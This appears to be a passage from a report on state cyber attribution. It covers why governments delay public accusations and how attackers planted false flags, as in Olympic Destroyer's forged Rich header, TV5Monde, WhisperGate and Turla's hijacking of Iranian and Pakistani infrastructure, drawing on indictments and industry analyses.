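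## Why governments delay or withhold attribution

On 13 April 2018, Dutch counter-intelligence officers arrested four men in a rented car next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The men had arrived from Moscow on diplomatic passports, and they had a receipt for a taxi from a Russian GRU barracks to the airport. According to SWP, call logs on their phones also led to GRU headquarters. The Dutch put the men on a plane to Russia the next day, but did not publicly accuse Russia until 4 October, 174 days after the arrests.

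Identifying the responsible state must have taken very little of that time, so the case shows the delay between knowing and announcing more clearly than the leaks about WannaCry and NotPetya do.

In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) reconstruct what the Dutch did in those six months. The Dutch decided whether and how to go public, and joined Britain and the United States in persuading other governments to make their own statements. On the day of the announcement, US prosecutors charged seven GRU officers, including the four from the car. By the end of the next day, seventeen other states and two international organisations had given their support. Because nothing had leaked, the Dutch could choose when to make the announcement. Egloff and Smeets worked mainly from press reports and official statements, which are better evidence of what the delay achieved than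 of what ministers intended.

### Deciding whether to announce

Egloff and Smeets suggest that a government first decide what it wants from an announcement. It may want to establish what behaviour is unacceptable, deter the attacker, or force it to replace exposed tools. It may also want to help possible victims defend themselves, build a coalition, or raise the standing and budgets of its own agencies.

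Quick attribution serves some of these aims. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, explained that network owners fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it. A government that wants twenty allies to condemn the attacker has more reason to wait.

The government then weighs four groups of factors:

| Factor | Reasons to name the state | Reasons to wait or stay silent |
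|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Strong evidence; a leak is likely anyway; publicity would ruin expensive secret tools | Doubt about the state's role; publicity would expose a valuable source |
| Severity | The act is one the government's own services would not commit | Ordinary espionage; an attacker who wants the attention |
| Geopolitical situation | An accusation would give leverage in coming talks | The intruder is an ally; an accusation would spoil talks or prejudice a trial |
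| Handling and follow-on actions | Allies are ready to join; sanctions or other measures need a named culprit | Allies need more time; the accused state may retaliate |

A government can announce an attribution publicly, convey it privately to the adversary, or keep it within the government and perhaps its partners. Egloff and Smeets don't assign weights to the factors in the framework, and they say it is not a predictive model. Officials can use it as a checklist, but an outsider could use it to explain almost any delay after the fact.

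In the chapter *Time*, Guitton argues that political circumstances matter more than how much time has passed. A government may know who attacked it but decide it is the wrong time to accuse them, in which case faster forensic work would not bring the announcement forward. The United States, for example, unsealed its 2014 charges against five Chinese officers during preparations for a presidential summit with China. Egloff and Smeets see this as a way to gain leverage in the talks.

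Guitton's argument is convincing for public attribution but applies less well to private attribution. A government can't retaliate secretly until it knows who attacked it, so the speed of the investigation still matters.

### Protecting sources and preparing charges

A government that names an attacker may reveal how it identified them. RSIS (2019), a research institute in Singapore, puts protecting intelligence sources first among a victim's reasons for not naming the attacker. Lawfare's *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* describes the problem as more acute in cyberspace than in other kinds of conflict. If the Dutch had explained in 2014 that they recognised Cozy Bear in the State Department's network through their access to the group's own network, the group would presumably have shut them out.

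Publicizing the OPCW arrests risked little, because Russia already knew that the Dutch had caught its officers. Egloff and Smeets think that a similar press conference would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by breaking into GRU computers. An accusation can also ruin an ally's operation if the ally is secretly watching the same group.

Publicity sometimes helps intelligence collection rather than harming it, because attackers may expose themselves as they hurry to clean up and find out how they were caught. A government could also publish only the attacker's methods that it finds hardest to observe, hoping the attacker will switch to ones it can watch more easily. This is difficult to do well, and other groups will also learn from what it publishes.

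Outsiders can't check whether a government is staying silent to protect a source. A government might say it cannot discuss the evidence whether it has an informant inside the GRU or only a few doubtful IP addresses.

Criminal cases can also delay a public accusation, but only if the government announces the accusation and the charges together, as the United States did over Equifax. An early accusation may prejudice a trial, and prosecutors need evidence they can show in court. SWP reports that the US case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer charged over WannaCry, drew on about 1,000 email and social media accounts and 85 international letters. In that case, the United States had publicly blamed North Korea nine months before it announced the charges.

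The White House also does not control when charges appear. The Justice Department decides independently whether to seek an indictment and may tell other agencies only late in the process, according to Christina Rupp and Alexandra Paulus, who compared 164 official attributions for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. *Strategic Publicity?*, a thesis on US attributions from 2010 to 2020, found no unified policy process behind them. Some delays may therefore result from agencies working to their own timetables rather than from a decision to wait.

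### Agreeing with allies

SWP studied five cases in which the EU eventually imposed sanctions: WannaCry, NotPetya, Cloud Hopper, the attempted OPCW intrusion and the 2015 intrusion into Germany's Bundestag. The Bundestag case took longest.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2015 | An employee of a parliamentary group probably opens a malicious link in an email supposedly from the UN |
| 5–6 May 2015 | The intruders obtain administrators' rights and reach up to 50 more systems |
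| June 2015 | Claudio Guarnieri, an independent researcher, points to the Russian group APT28; the head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency suspects a foreign service |
| 2016 | The agency's head blames the Russian state |
| Autumn 2018 | The German government says that the GRU is almost certainly behind APT28 |
| May 2019 | The EU creates a legal basis for sanctions over cyberattacks |
| May 2020 | Chancellor Angela Merkel says there is "hard evidence" of Russian involvement |
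| 22 October 2020 | The EU sanctions a GRU unit and two officers |

The EU took almost five and a half years to impose sanctions over the Bundestag intrusion, but for the first four it had no sanctions regime for cyberattacks. All five of SWP's cases began before that regime existed, so the time from intrusion to sanctions partly reflects how long the EU took to write the law. Once the law was in place, the Bundestag sanctions took another 17 months and the first sanctions in the other cases took about 14. Those shorter periods are a better guide to a future case, although governments had already had years to collect evidence before the law was in place.

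The evidence against the Bundestag intruders also improved during the delay. German police drew on the US investigation into the 2016 theft of emails from the Democratic Party, which led to charges against twelve GRU officers in July 2018. Germany's intelligence chief had blamed Russia two years earlier, but the EU had to identify specific people and organisations before it could sanction them. SWP did not study how the security agencies reached their conclusions or shared information with each other, so its dates cannot show how much of the delay was due to investigation and how much to politics.

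EU sanctions require a unanimous decision by the member states, and only a few of them can attribute an intrusion themselves and are willing to share what they know. SWP names Sweden, the Netherlands, Estonia, Austria, France and Germany among them. Even these countries hesitate to share intelligence, because it can reveal how good their own cyber defences are. Only six of the 27 members publicly reaffirmed the 2020 sanctions against Russia. SWP recommends allowing a qualified majority to impose sanctions. That would stop a single government from blocking them, but members would still need convincing evidence, which other countries are reluctant to share.

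The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, are quicker because they have an established way of preparing joint statements. EU members sometimes join them, as they did in two of the five joint attributions that Rottinger and colleagues recorded for 2025. None of the five concerned an incident against an EU member.

That December, Denmark acted alone in blaming NoName057(16) and a second hacker group for attacks on Danish organisations. Nine days earlier, at least nine EU members had signed the advisory that linked both groups to the Russian state, but Denmark had not. Rottinger and colleagues see Denmark's separate attribution as a possible sign of fragmentation. Their count of joint attributions includes only statements in which several countries make a shared assessment, so it does not measure how many governments had privately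 reached the same conclusion.

### Escalation and ordinary spying

Public accusations can make a dispute harder to contain. Defense One (2017) points out that a government that admits it was attacked may feel pressure to strike back, so silence can suit both sides. If the victim has already complained in private, the attacker may see a public accusation as an escalation. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* adds that a government may not want to reveal which attacks it would respond to, because the attacker could then stay just below the threshold for a response.

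An essay in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, a collection by Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), proposes private channels modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s, US and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, sometimes with fatal collisions. Under the agreement, the two sides took complaints to each other's naval attachés and met every year to review them, which reduced the pressure to respond in public. The comparison is weaker for espionage, because a state that steals secrets usually wants to continue, while neither navy gained much from a collision.

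A mistaken accusation would damage a government's credibility. Even a correct one can cause problems at home. Rupp and Paulus note that blaming a state may affect whether victims can claim on their insurance.

Governments also hesitate to condemn other states for what their own intelligence services do. Every country outlaws spying on itself, but international law has few rules on peacetime espionage. Egloff and Smeets point out that the NSA had deep access to United Nations networks, which made the attempted hack of the OPCW an awkward example of forbidden behaviour. They suggest that governments wanting to set norms should condemn acts they would not commit themselves, such as industrial espionage or election interference.

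Governments may also withhold attribution when the intruder is an ally. Canada's signals intelligence agency tracked an espionage operation by the French foreign intelligence service, and publicly accusing France would have served little purpose. However, most well-known espionage cases did end in a formal accusation against China or Russia.

### What official statements contain

Rupp and Paulus compared attributions made by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan between May 2014 and May 2023, including technical warnings, political statements, criminal charges and sanctions. Technical warnings were the most common kind, and only the United States first named a state through charges or sanctions.

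Fourteen US bodies made attributions, compared with six in Australia, four in Japan and three in Germany. The FBI and CISA, with its parent department, made them most often, while the State Department was involved in only about 13 per cent of the US attributions. An official accusation is therefore often a warning to network owners without a diplomatic protest. Rupp and Paulus counted each channel separately when a government used several at once for the same operation, so the 109 US attributions represent fewer than 109 decisions to accuse someone.

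The statements also differ in whom they blame. Rupp and Paulus distinguish seven levels of detail, from individuals working for a state body to only the name of a threat group. Statements in between blame an agency, people acting for an agency or government, a government itself, or a country. The statements have tended to become more specific, but governments have only occasionally cited technical evidence and have rarely given a level of confidence or likelihood.

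Much work can remain after an investigation. In Germany, any of the ministries involved can start the attribution procedure. Intelligence agencies and the national cybersecurity agency collect technical information while the Foreign Office consults allies. The Foreign Office then proposes whether and how to respond, and all the ministries have to agree. Australia's former cyber ambassador, Tobias Feakin, said his government tried to get as close as possible to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A government with that standard may be confident enough to act privately long before it is ready to attribute the intrusion publicly.

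### Penalties before and after the announcement

Russia faced consequences for the OPCW operation in stages. The Dutch expelled its officers within a day of catching them, the public accusation and US charges came after almost six months, and the EU imposed sanctions after 27 months. Someone who looked only at the public record in the summer of 2018 would have thought Russia had faced no consequences.

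Governments have other private options. They can summon an ambassador, deliver a formal protest or carry out a cyber operation of their own. Singapore's government said it knew who had stolen the records of 1.5 million patients from the health provider SingHealth in 2018 and had taken appropriate action, but did not identify the attacker or describe the action. The essay on naval incidents suggests that states which do not attribute publicly are more likely to retaliate than to use legal or diplomatic penalties. It gives no figures, and secret retaliation would be hard to count.

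Delay still benefits the attacker. Public charges and sanctions need a named target, and a government can hardly condemn a state at the United Nations without accusing it. Until the government names them, the people responsible may keep their bank accounts and freedom to travel, and their state can use what it stole. An attacker who expects only public penalties might reasonably give them less weight if they are likely to come years later. He can't be as confident that private penalties will come late, because he doesn't know when his victim will identify him.

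Outsiders rarely know when a government privately attributed an intrusion, because the public announcement sets only the latest possible date. A government that names a state ten months after discovering an intrusion may have been sure after ten days, or only in the final week. Rupp and Paulus think that public attributions are probably only a fragment of the total. The few known dates of private attributions come from arrests, leaks and voluntary government disclosures, and these cases may have been unusually quick or slow.

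## The false flags in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Wi-Fi and display screens failed, and spectators could not print their tickets because the Games' website was down. Within days, researchers had linked the malware to China, North Korea and Russia, partly because its makers had planted false flags in it. The case is unusually well documented because security companies published their findings as they investigated, and US prosecutors later described the attack almost hour by hour.

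### The attack and the first suspects

The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), an indictment of six GRU officers, alleges that the attackers were inside the network of an IT supplier to the Games by 21 December 2017, 50 days before the attack. They stole passwords from more than 16,000 of the supplier's computers and servers and read its plans of the Olympic network. On the evening of the opening ceremony, they released the malware on the supplier's network and, through a second supplier, on the organising committee's. The malware collected passwords from each computer and used them to copy itself to the next. One component, a wiper, destroyed files and left machines unable to restart.

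The organisers had their systems working again in about 12 hours. On 11 February they confirmed a cyberattack but named no suspect. The next day, researchers at Talos, part of the network company Cisco, published *Olympic Destroyer*, the first public analysis of the malware. They had only moderate confidence that they had found the malware used in the attack.

Suspicion soon fell on three countries. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts that on 12 February Cisco Talos noticed similarities to NotPetya, which Britain and the United States publicly blamed on Russia three days later. Also on 12 February, the Israeli company Intezer claimed that small fragments of the code were "uniquely linked" to three Chinese groups, according to SecurityWeek. MIT Technology Review's *The Olympics has been hit by new and destructive malware* (2018) reported the next day that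 CrowdStrike researchers suggested Russia was responsible. CrowdStrike had seen the Russian group APT28 stealing passwords from sports organisations in late 2017, but one of its vice-presidents said that no evidence connected the group to the Olympic attack.

On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) also reported small similarities between Olympic Destroyer and the malware of Lazarus, the North Korean group. The company did not attribute the attack to anyone, and thought someone might have mixed in unrelated code to confuse researchers.

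In a second analysis, which Malpedia dates to 26 February, Cisco Talos went through the main clues and looked for other explanations.

| Clue | Whose malware it resembled | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 per cent of the code matched a password-stealing tool | APT3 (China) | Both may derive from Mimikatz, a free program |
| A function for generating encryption keys | APT10 (China) | None offered; Intezer had seen it only in APT10's malware |
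| A file name, "evtchk.txt" | Lazarus (North Korea) | A published report listed very similar names |
| A wiper that overwrote only the start of large files | Lazarus (North Korea) | A published report described the method |
| The channel that carried stolen passwords to the main program | NotPetya (Russia) | None offered |
| Unused traces of a leaked exploit | NotPetya (Russia) | A trap, or the remains of an abandoned feature |

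Some of these resemblances may have been accidental. Many attackers use Mimikatz, so the match with APT3's tool may not have been an attempt to frame China. Britain later said that the attackers had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, but the US indictment names only Lazarus as a group they imitated.

### The forged Rich header

Kaspersky had meanwhile found a much more specific link to Lazarus. Microsoft's Visual Studio usually adds a short record, called the Rich header, to the programs it builds. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains that this record lists the tools that produced the parts of the program, their version numbers, and how many parts each tool produced. Two programs with the same header probably came from the same working environment, so analysts can treat the header as a fingerprint.

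On 13 February, Kaspersky discovered that the wiper's Rich header was identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. No other file known to the company, harmless or malicious, had that header. Coincidence was therefore very unlikely, and the only serious explanations were that the wiper came from the same group or that someone had copied the header. Analysts had little reason to expect a copy, because Kaspersky knew of no earlier case in which anyone had used this kind of evidence for attribution, so a forger could not count on researchers checking it.

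Kaspersky has given two accounts of how its researchers reacted to the match. Its press release, *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), says they reached a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. Its technical article says the match seemed too good to be true from the start. Either way, the company did not publish the match as evidence against North Korea.

The attackers' other habits did not fit Lazarus well. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and did not store them in the program. The Olympic Destroyer attackers used the password "123" and stored it in the malware itself. North Korea also had no obvious motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the opening ceremony.

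The researchers therefore compared the header with the program itself. According to the header, the wiper was built with Visual Studio 6. But the program referred to a Microsoft component released after Visual Studio 6, and it began with start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The header omitted the 2010 tools, which a genuine header would have listed, and included parts made with Visual Studio 6 that were missing from the program. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had copied the header from Bluenoroff's malware.

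A second version of the wiper supported this conclusion. It had a header that appeared genuine, and it did its damage at once instead of waiting an hour. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it at 7:42 p.m. Korean time on the day of the ceremony. According to the indictment, they launched the wiper on the IT supplier's network at about that time. Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the false header.

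The forgery alone does not clear Lazarus, which could have planted a flawed copy of its own header so that researchers would find the flaw and look elsewhere. Kaspersky thought this unlikely. The trick would have worked only if researchers noticed both the match and the mistake, and the attackers could not have counted on that. Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov claimed "100% confidence" that Lazarus was not responsible, according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). That conclusion depends on judgements about motive and habits as well as on the header.

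### What pointed to Russia

US intelligence agencies had a suspect before Kaspersky published any of this. On 25 February, SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) relayed a *Washington Post* report that unnamed officials blamed the GRU. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’ and tried to make it look like North* (2018) adds that the GRU broke into South Korean routers in January, had access to as many as 300 computers connected with the Games by early February, and deployed new malware on the day of the opening. The hackers used North Korean IP addresses as a disguise and were thought to belong to the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, the unit behind NotPetya.

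The officials published no evidence, so readers could not check their claims. Security experts said it was unclear whether the GRU's access had caused the disruption at the ceremony.

The technical evidence available in March was weaker. Kaspersky's researchers examined a server at a Pyeongchang hotel that the malware had hit, and found that it had been in contact with a machine in Argentina. The buyer of that machine had used NordVPN, a commercial service that conceals a user's internet address. The attackers had also used the hosting company MonoVM. APT28 had used both services before, but anyone could buy them with bitcoin.

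In June, Kaspersky's *Hades, the actor behind Olympic Destroyer is still alive* reported the resemblance to APT28 with only low to moderate confidence. It also described new phishing documents, apparently from the same attackers, aimed at European laboratories that work on chemical and biological threats. One document mentioned a conference run by a Swiss laboratory that had helped investigate the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in England. Russia had an obvious interest in that investigation, though the attackers' other new targets included Russian financial organisations.

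The 2020 indictment gives more evidence connecting the attack to Russia. It charges officers of Unit 74455, also called the Main Centre for Special Technologies, and alleges that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, worked on both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. A third, Artem Ochichenko, allegedly set up email accounts for phishing an Olympic timekeeping company, using infrastructure that the attackers also used for the malware. Shortly after releasing the malware, the attackers logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of the damage.

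Some of the evidence was public before the Games. CrowdStrike's *Malicious Spear-Phishing Campaign Targets Upcoming Winter Olympics in South Korea* (2018) described an email that appeared to come from South Korea's counter-terrorism centre. The indictment attributes an email with the same false sender to Anatoliy Kovalev, another of the six officers. Investigators needed other information to connect the email to a person.

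Russia also had a motive in a long-running dispute over doping. Doping findings had kept 111 Russian athletes out of the 2016 Summer Games, and on 5 December 2017 the International Olympic Committee banned Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of a state doping programme. The ban cannot be the whole explanation, since the officers had allegedly begun preparing their phishing campaign a month earlier.

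The indictment also alleges that the officers studied Lazarus's malware in the months before the attack in order to imitate it. Investigators could hardly have learned this from Olympic Destroyer alone. The indictment does not give the source of this claim, but the US Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020), thanks Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco, the South Korean government and Britain's intelligence services for their help. The allegations remain unproven, and The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics* reported that Russia denies them.

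### The leak, the forgery and the charges

| Date | Days after the attack | Event | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2018 at the latest | 16 | The press reports a US intelligence assessment | The unit thought responsible, without evidence |
| 8 March 2018 | 27 | Kaspersky shows that the Rich header is a forgery | Strong evidence against the North Korean lead, but no culprit |
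| 19 October 2020 | 983 | The United States announces charges | The unit, six named officers and detailed allegations |

The leaked assessment named the same unit as the charges did 32 months later. Kaspersky's tentative comparison with APT28 pointed to the right country and intelligence service, but to a different unit. The agencies evidently did not need to wait for Kaspersky to publish its proof. They may have discovered the forgery themselves, or had such good access to the GRU that they hardly needed evidence from the malware.

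Britain named the GRU on the same day as the US announcement. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) gives the National Cyber Security Centre's high-confidence assessment that Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. The published accounts of what the unnamed US officials said in February 2018 include no confidence level, so it is unclear how much surer the agencies had become by 2020.

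The 983-day lag was longer than even the 30 months it took to charge Chinese officers over Equifax. For NotPetya, which the United States and Britain blame on the same unit, the lag was 233 days. The false flags could account for some of the difference if officials wanted to rule out North Korea before speaking publicly, but other explanations seem more important. The charges covered several operations, the last of them in October 2019, so prosecutors could not have brought the same case much sooner. South Korea was also responsible for protecting the Games, and one US official had called the risk of further disruption at the closing ceremony "essentially a Korean problem".

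### What the deception achieved

The false flags confused public discussion. Vitaly Kamluk, who led Kaspersky's research in the Asia-Pacific region, told Dark Reading that the attackers had "fooled a lot of smart people". Yet Recorded Future and Cisco Talos declined to blame anyone, and Kaspersky held back its match with Lazarus. The deception seems to have left analysts unsure more often than it convinced them that North Korea was responsible.

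The false flags also made genuine clues less useful. If the indictment is right, Olympic Destroyer resembled NotPetya partly because the same people had worked on both. But in February 2018, analysts who had only the malware could not tell that this resemblance was real and the one to Lazarus was planted. Kaspersky pointed out that the code differed from NotPetya's in many ways, and that anyone could have copied the shared techniques from security blogs.

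Cisco Talos concluded that the case should make people question attribution based only on software. It also warned that a government could cite a researcher's mistaken attribution to support its own denial. Kamluk went further and told Reuters that attribution was "getting impossible". By then, the press had reported which GRU unit US intelligence suspected. His pessimism was reasonable for a company that had to work from malware and rented servers, but it did not apply to agencies with other sources. Cisco Talos had made the same distinction, adding that organisations with such sources may be the least willing to share what they know.

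The false flags did not stop governments from officially blaming the GRU. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists two official attributions, by the United States and Britain, and both name Russia. The public had no official answer for more than two and a half years, but the deception may have caused little of that delay.

False flags may succeed more often than this case suggests, but nobody can calculate how often, because a successful one would appear in the records as an attack by the wrong country. Kaspersky caught this one because the header did not fit the program, and its researchers had a reason to check and access to an affected server. Many companies were also studying the malware, because the attack had interrupted a ceremony watched around the world. A quiet theft might attract only one investigator, who could stop at the first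 convincing match. Kaspersky also suggested that the attackers might have been testing how researchers respond to false clues, in which case their next attempt could be better.

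## Other cases of deliberate misdirection

The officers behind Olympic Destroyer allegedly copied another group's traces into their own malware. State intruders have also posed as activists, planted words in a foreign language and worked through another country's hackers. Investigators seem to take longer to see through a deception that affects more of the evidence.

### Assumed identities

On 8 April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours. They called themselves the Cyber Caliphate and used the station's social media accounts to post propaganda for the Islamic State (ISIS). Hackers using the same name had hijacked the US Central Command's Twitter account in January, so the claim was easy to believe. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*, the French authorities thought the attack was terrorism.

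Two months later, on 9 June, the security company FireEye told reporters that the Russian group APT28 was probably responsible, according to BuzzFeed News' *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS To Hack French TV*. The website where the Cyber Caliphate had published its TV5Monde material was in the same block of internet addresses as known APT28 machines, and it used a server and a domain registrar that APT28 had used before. According to The Moscow Times (2015), a French judicial source said that week that Islamist militants were no longer the main lead.

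Other experts read the evidence differently. France's cybersecurity agency had sent technical traces of the intrusion to 43 media organisations, and the magazine *L'Express* showed them to the security company Trend Micro. Ferguson (2015), in *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate*, wrote for the company that the traces clearly showed APT28's malware but did not connect it to the sabotage. He thought APT28 and a band of Islamist hackers might have broken in separately, APT28 might have passed information to the Islamists, or APT28 might have done everything and blamed them. Ferguson leaned towards separate intrusions because APT28 often spied on media companies and such a conspicuous attack would have been out of character.

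His caution was reasonable, because malware inside the station could not show whether there had been one intruder or two. FireEye's evidence was more useful because it connected APT28 to the people who claimed the attack, but it was not conclusive either, since unrelated customers can rent addresses in the same block.

Governments took much longer to say anything. In October 2018 Britain listed "CyberCaliphate" among the names used for hackers of the GRU. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed the GRU on 29 April 2025, ten years and three weeks after the attack. This was France's first public accusation against APT28, according to the Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference*. The false identity explains little of the delay, because French investigators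 had largely stopped believing in it by June 2015.

Russia's motive is still unclear. TV5's director-general told the BBC that the malware had come close to destroying the network (*How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'*). FireEye's Jen Weedon thought the attack might have been a trial run for shutting down a broadcaster.

A false identity fooled even fewer people in January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when attackers defaced Ukrainian government websites and released WhisperGate, malware that destroys data. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) says the attackers posed as Polish hackers by leaving messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. Ukraine's government blamed Russia within three days. The Polish messages did not disguise the timing or the choice of victim, and they may have been meant more to stir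 up bad feeling between Poles and Ukrainians than to deceive investigators.

Analysts disagreed for much longer about which Russians were responsible. Within a week, CrowdStrike noted that the malware was reminiscent of NotPetya, the work of the GRU group Sandworm (Unit 74455). The security company ESET later attributed WhisperGate and other destructive attacks on Ukraine to Sandworm, "with varying degrees of confidence". Adamov had reached the same conclusion in earlier research. Microsoft instead tracked the attackers under a provisional label, and in June 2023 described them as a separate GRU group. In September 2024, almost 32 months after the attack, US prosecutors charged a young Russian civilian, Amin Stigal, and five officers of GRU Unit 29155, which is better known for assassinations and sabotage. In 2025 the investigative outlet *The Insider* reported that it was Stigal's father,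 Timur, who had run the operations.

Software had the same difficulty as the analysts. Adamov and Carlsson gave details of WhisperGate to eight classifiers trained on ten groups. Five ranked Sandworm first, and three chose Ember Bear, CrowdStrike's name for the Unit 29155 group. ChatGPT put Sandworm at 80 per cent and left Ember Bear out of its five suspects. It switched to Ember Bear, at 85 per cent, after the researchers added intelligence reports about that group. The researchers count this as a success, but ChatGPT's reply treats the reports as information that the data belonged to Ember Bear, so the researchers had more or less supplied the answer.

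The mistake about the unit arose because two units of one service had used similar methods against the same country, not because of the Polish messages.

### Planted words

Lazarus, the North Korean group, tried a smaller deception in malware used against banks. In a campaign that came to light in early February 2017, it infected the website of Poland's financial regulator to reach the banks whose staff visited it. BAE Systems found that some of the malware took commands in Russian, spelled in Latin letters. Several words contained mistakes that a native speaker would be unlikely to make. The word for "client", for example, was spelled as it is pronounced, not in the usual way. BAE concluded that whoever wrote the malware did not speak Russian and had probably used an online translator.

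BAE published this less than three weeks after the first press reports of the attacks. By then BAE and Symantec had linked other tools from the same campaign to Lazarus, so Russian-speaking attackers never became the leading explanation. A better translation might have kept analysts busy for longer, but the evidence from the other tools would still have pointed to Lazarus.

Planted language can also confuse investigators without framing anyone. Davis and colleagues describe a campaign called Cloud Atlas, in which a Russian-speaking group used a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer, Arabic text and Hindi characters. No single country fits all of these clues. An analyst who notices the contradiction may suspect a trick, but can no longer use language to narrow the list of suspects.

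### Borrowed access

Some intruders take over another group's operation instead of imitating it. The best-known examples involve Turla, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard. The US agency CISA attributes Turla to Russia's FSB.

In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published warnings about Neuron and Nautilus, two malicious programs that it said Turla used. Investigators had found them on machines that also contained Turla's own program, Snake. In October 2019, 23 months after the first warning, the agency revised this account with help from the US National Security Agency. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) judged that both programs were "very likely Iranian in origin" and that their makers almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

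The agencies changed their minds after they studied more victims, many of them in the Middle East, and found the tools on machines without Snake. In some cases, someone using an address linked to Iranian hackers had installed the tools, and Turla had later connected to them from its own machines. Turla could not have done this without the Iranians' encryption keys. The agencies also found that Turla had broken into the Iranian group's own systems and copied files, lists of victims, passwords and records of the operators' keystrokes.

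One log recorded Turla searching more than 3,500 internet addresses for an Iranian backdoor. This helped to show that the Iranians were not Turla's partners, since partners could have told it where the backdoors were. The addresses were in at least 35 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to the NSA's version of the advisory (NSA, 2019). SC Media's *Russian Turla group masqueraded as Iranian hackers* misreports this as break-ins in more than 35 countries, but the advisory describes only a search.

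NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* warns that Turla's victims would have thought the attackers were Iranian. An organisation that found Neuron in 2018 and relied on the earlier warnings might have made the opposite mistake and blamed Russia for an intrusion by Iranians alone.

Symantec had publicly reported part of this in June 2019, when it described Turla using the Iranian group's infrastructure against one organisation in the Middle East. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* calls this the first publicly known case of one state's hackers hijacking another's infrastructure to reach more victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* lists two later cases, both from 2022, in which Turla reused an old criminal program called Andromeda and a backdoor belonging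 to a group based in Kazakhstan.

The most detailed case concerns a Pakistani espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156 and others call APT36 or SideCopy. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) says Turla had been inside the group's command-and-control servers since November 2022. *Snowblind* (Adamitis and English, 2024), a report for the network operator Lumen, counts 33 of these servers. Turla used them to install its own malware in Afghan government networks, including those of the foreign ministry and the intelligence service. By spring 2023 it had apparently also got into the Pakistani operators' own computers.

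Lumen carries a large amount of internet traffic, and its researchers were already watching the Pakistani group. They noticed that 11 of the group's servers were communicating with three machines rented from a provider it had not used in earlier campaigns. Microsoft recognised the three machines as Turla's. A victim in Kabul would not have been able to see the connection or tell that Turla was at the other end.

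In India, Turla mostly targeted the servers where the Pakistani group kept files stolen from Indian military and defence institutions, rather than the victims' own machines. Microsoft saw Turla use a Pakistani backdoor to install a tool on an Indian desktop only once, but says it may have missed other cases. An Indian investigator who blamed Pakistan would have been right about who broke in, but would have had little chance of discovering that Russia had the files too.

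This makes borrowed access much harder to detect than a planted clue. A forger has to make something that fits the rest of the evidence and may get it wrong, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did with the Rich header. But the Iranian tools were written by Iranians and the Pakistani servers belonged to a Pakistani group, so careful study of either would only have made an investigator more confident in a wrong or incomplete answer. The deception was exposed by a connection between two groups of attackers, usually found outside the victim's network.

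Borrowing has disadvantages for the intruder. Microsoft points out that the first group chose the victims, so what it collected may not be what the second group wants. If the first group is careless, a security alert about its tools can also expose the second. Turla also left evidence for investigators whenever it installed its own malware.

It is less clear that Turla mainly meant to deceive. Adamitis and English write that its method avoids or delays attribution and shifts blame to others. Microsoft judges that Turla borrows other groups' tools and infrastructure only to support espionage, which would make the confusion a useful side effect. But Microsoft also sees signs of disguise in Afghanistan and India, where Turla sometimes loaded its malware through the same legitimate program as the Pakistani group and used file names similar to that group's.

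### Confusion that nobody planned

Many misleading resemblances are unintentional. Adamov and Carlsson mention PlugX, Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, programs that many groups use. Some are public and others circulate privately.

Common suppliers cause a subtler problem, because a product used by several groups can look exclusive to one. Analysts may then merge the groups into one, or attribute one group's intrusion to another. The company that reportedly wrote malware for about ten Chinese groups is one such supplier. Attackers may also get their servers from a supplier. In August 2026 Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, reported on what it calls an "infrastructure quartermaster" with links to China.

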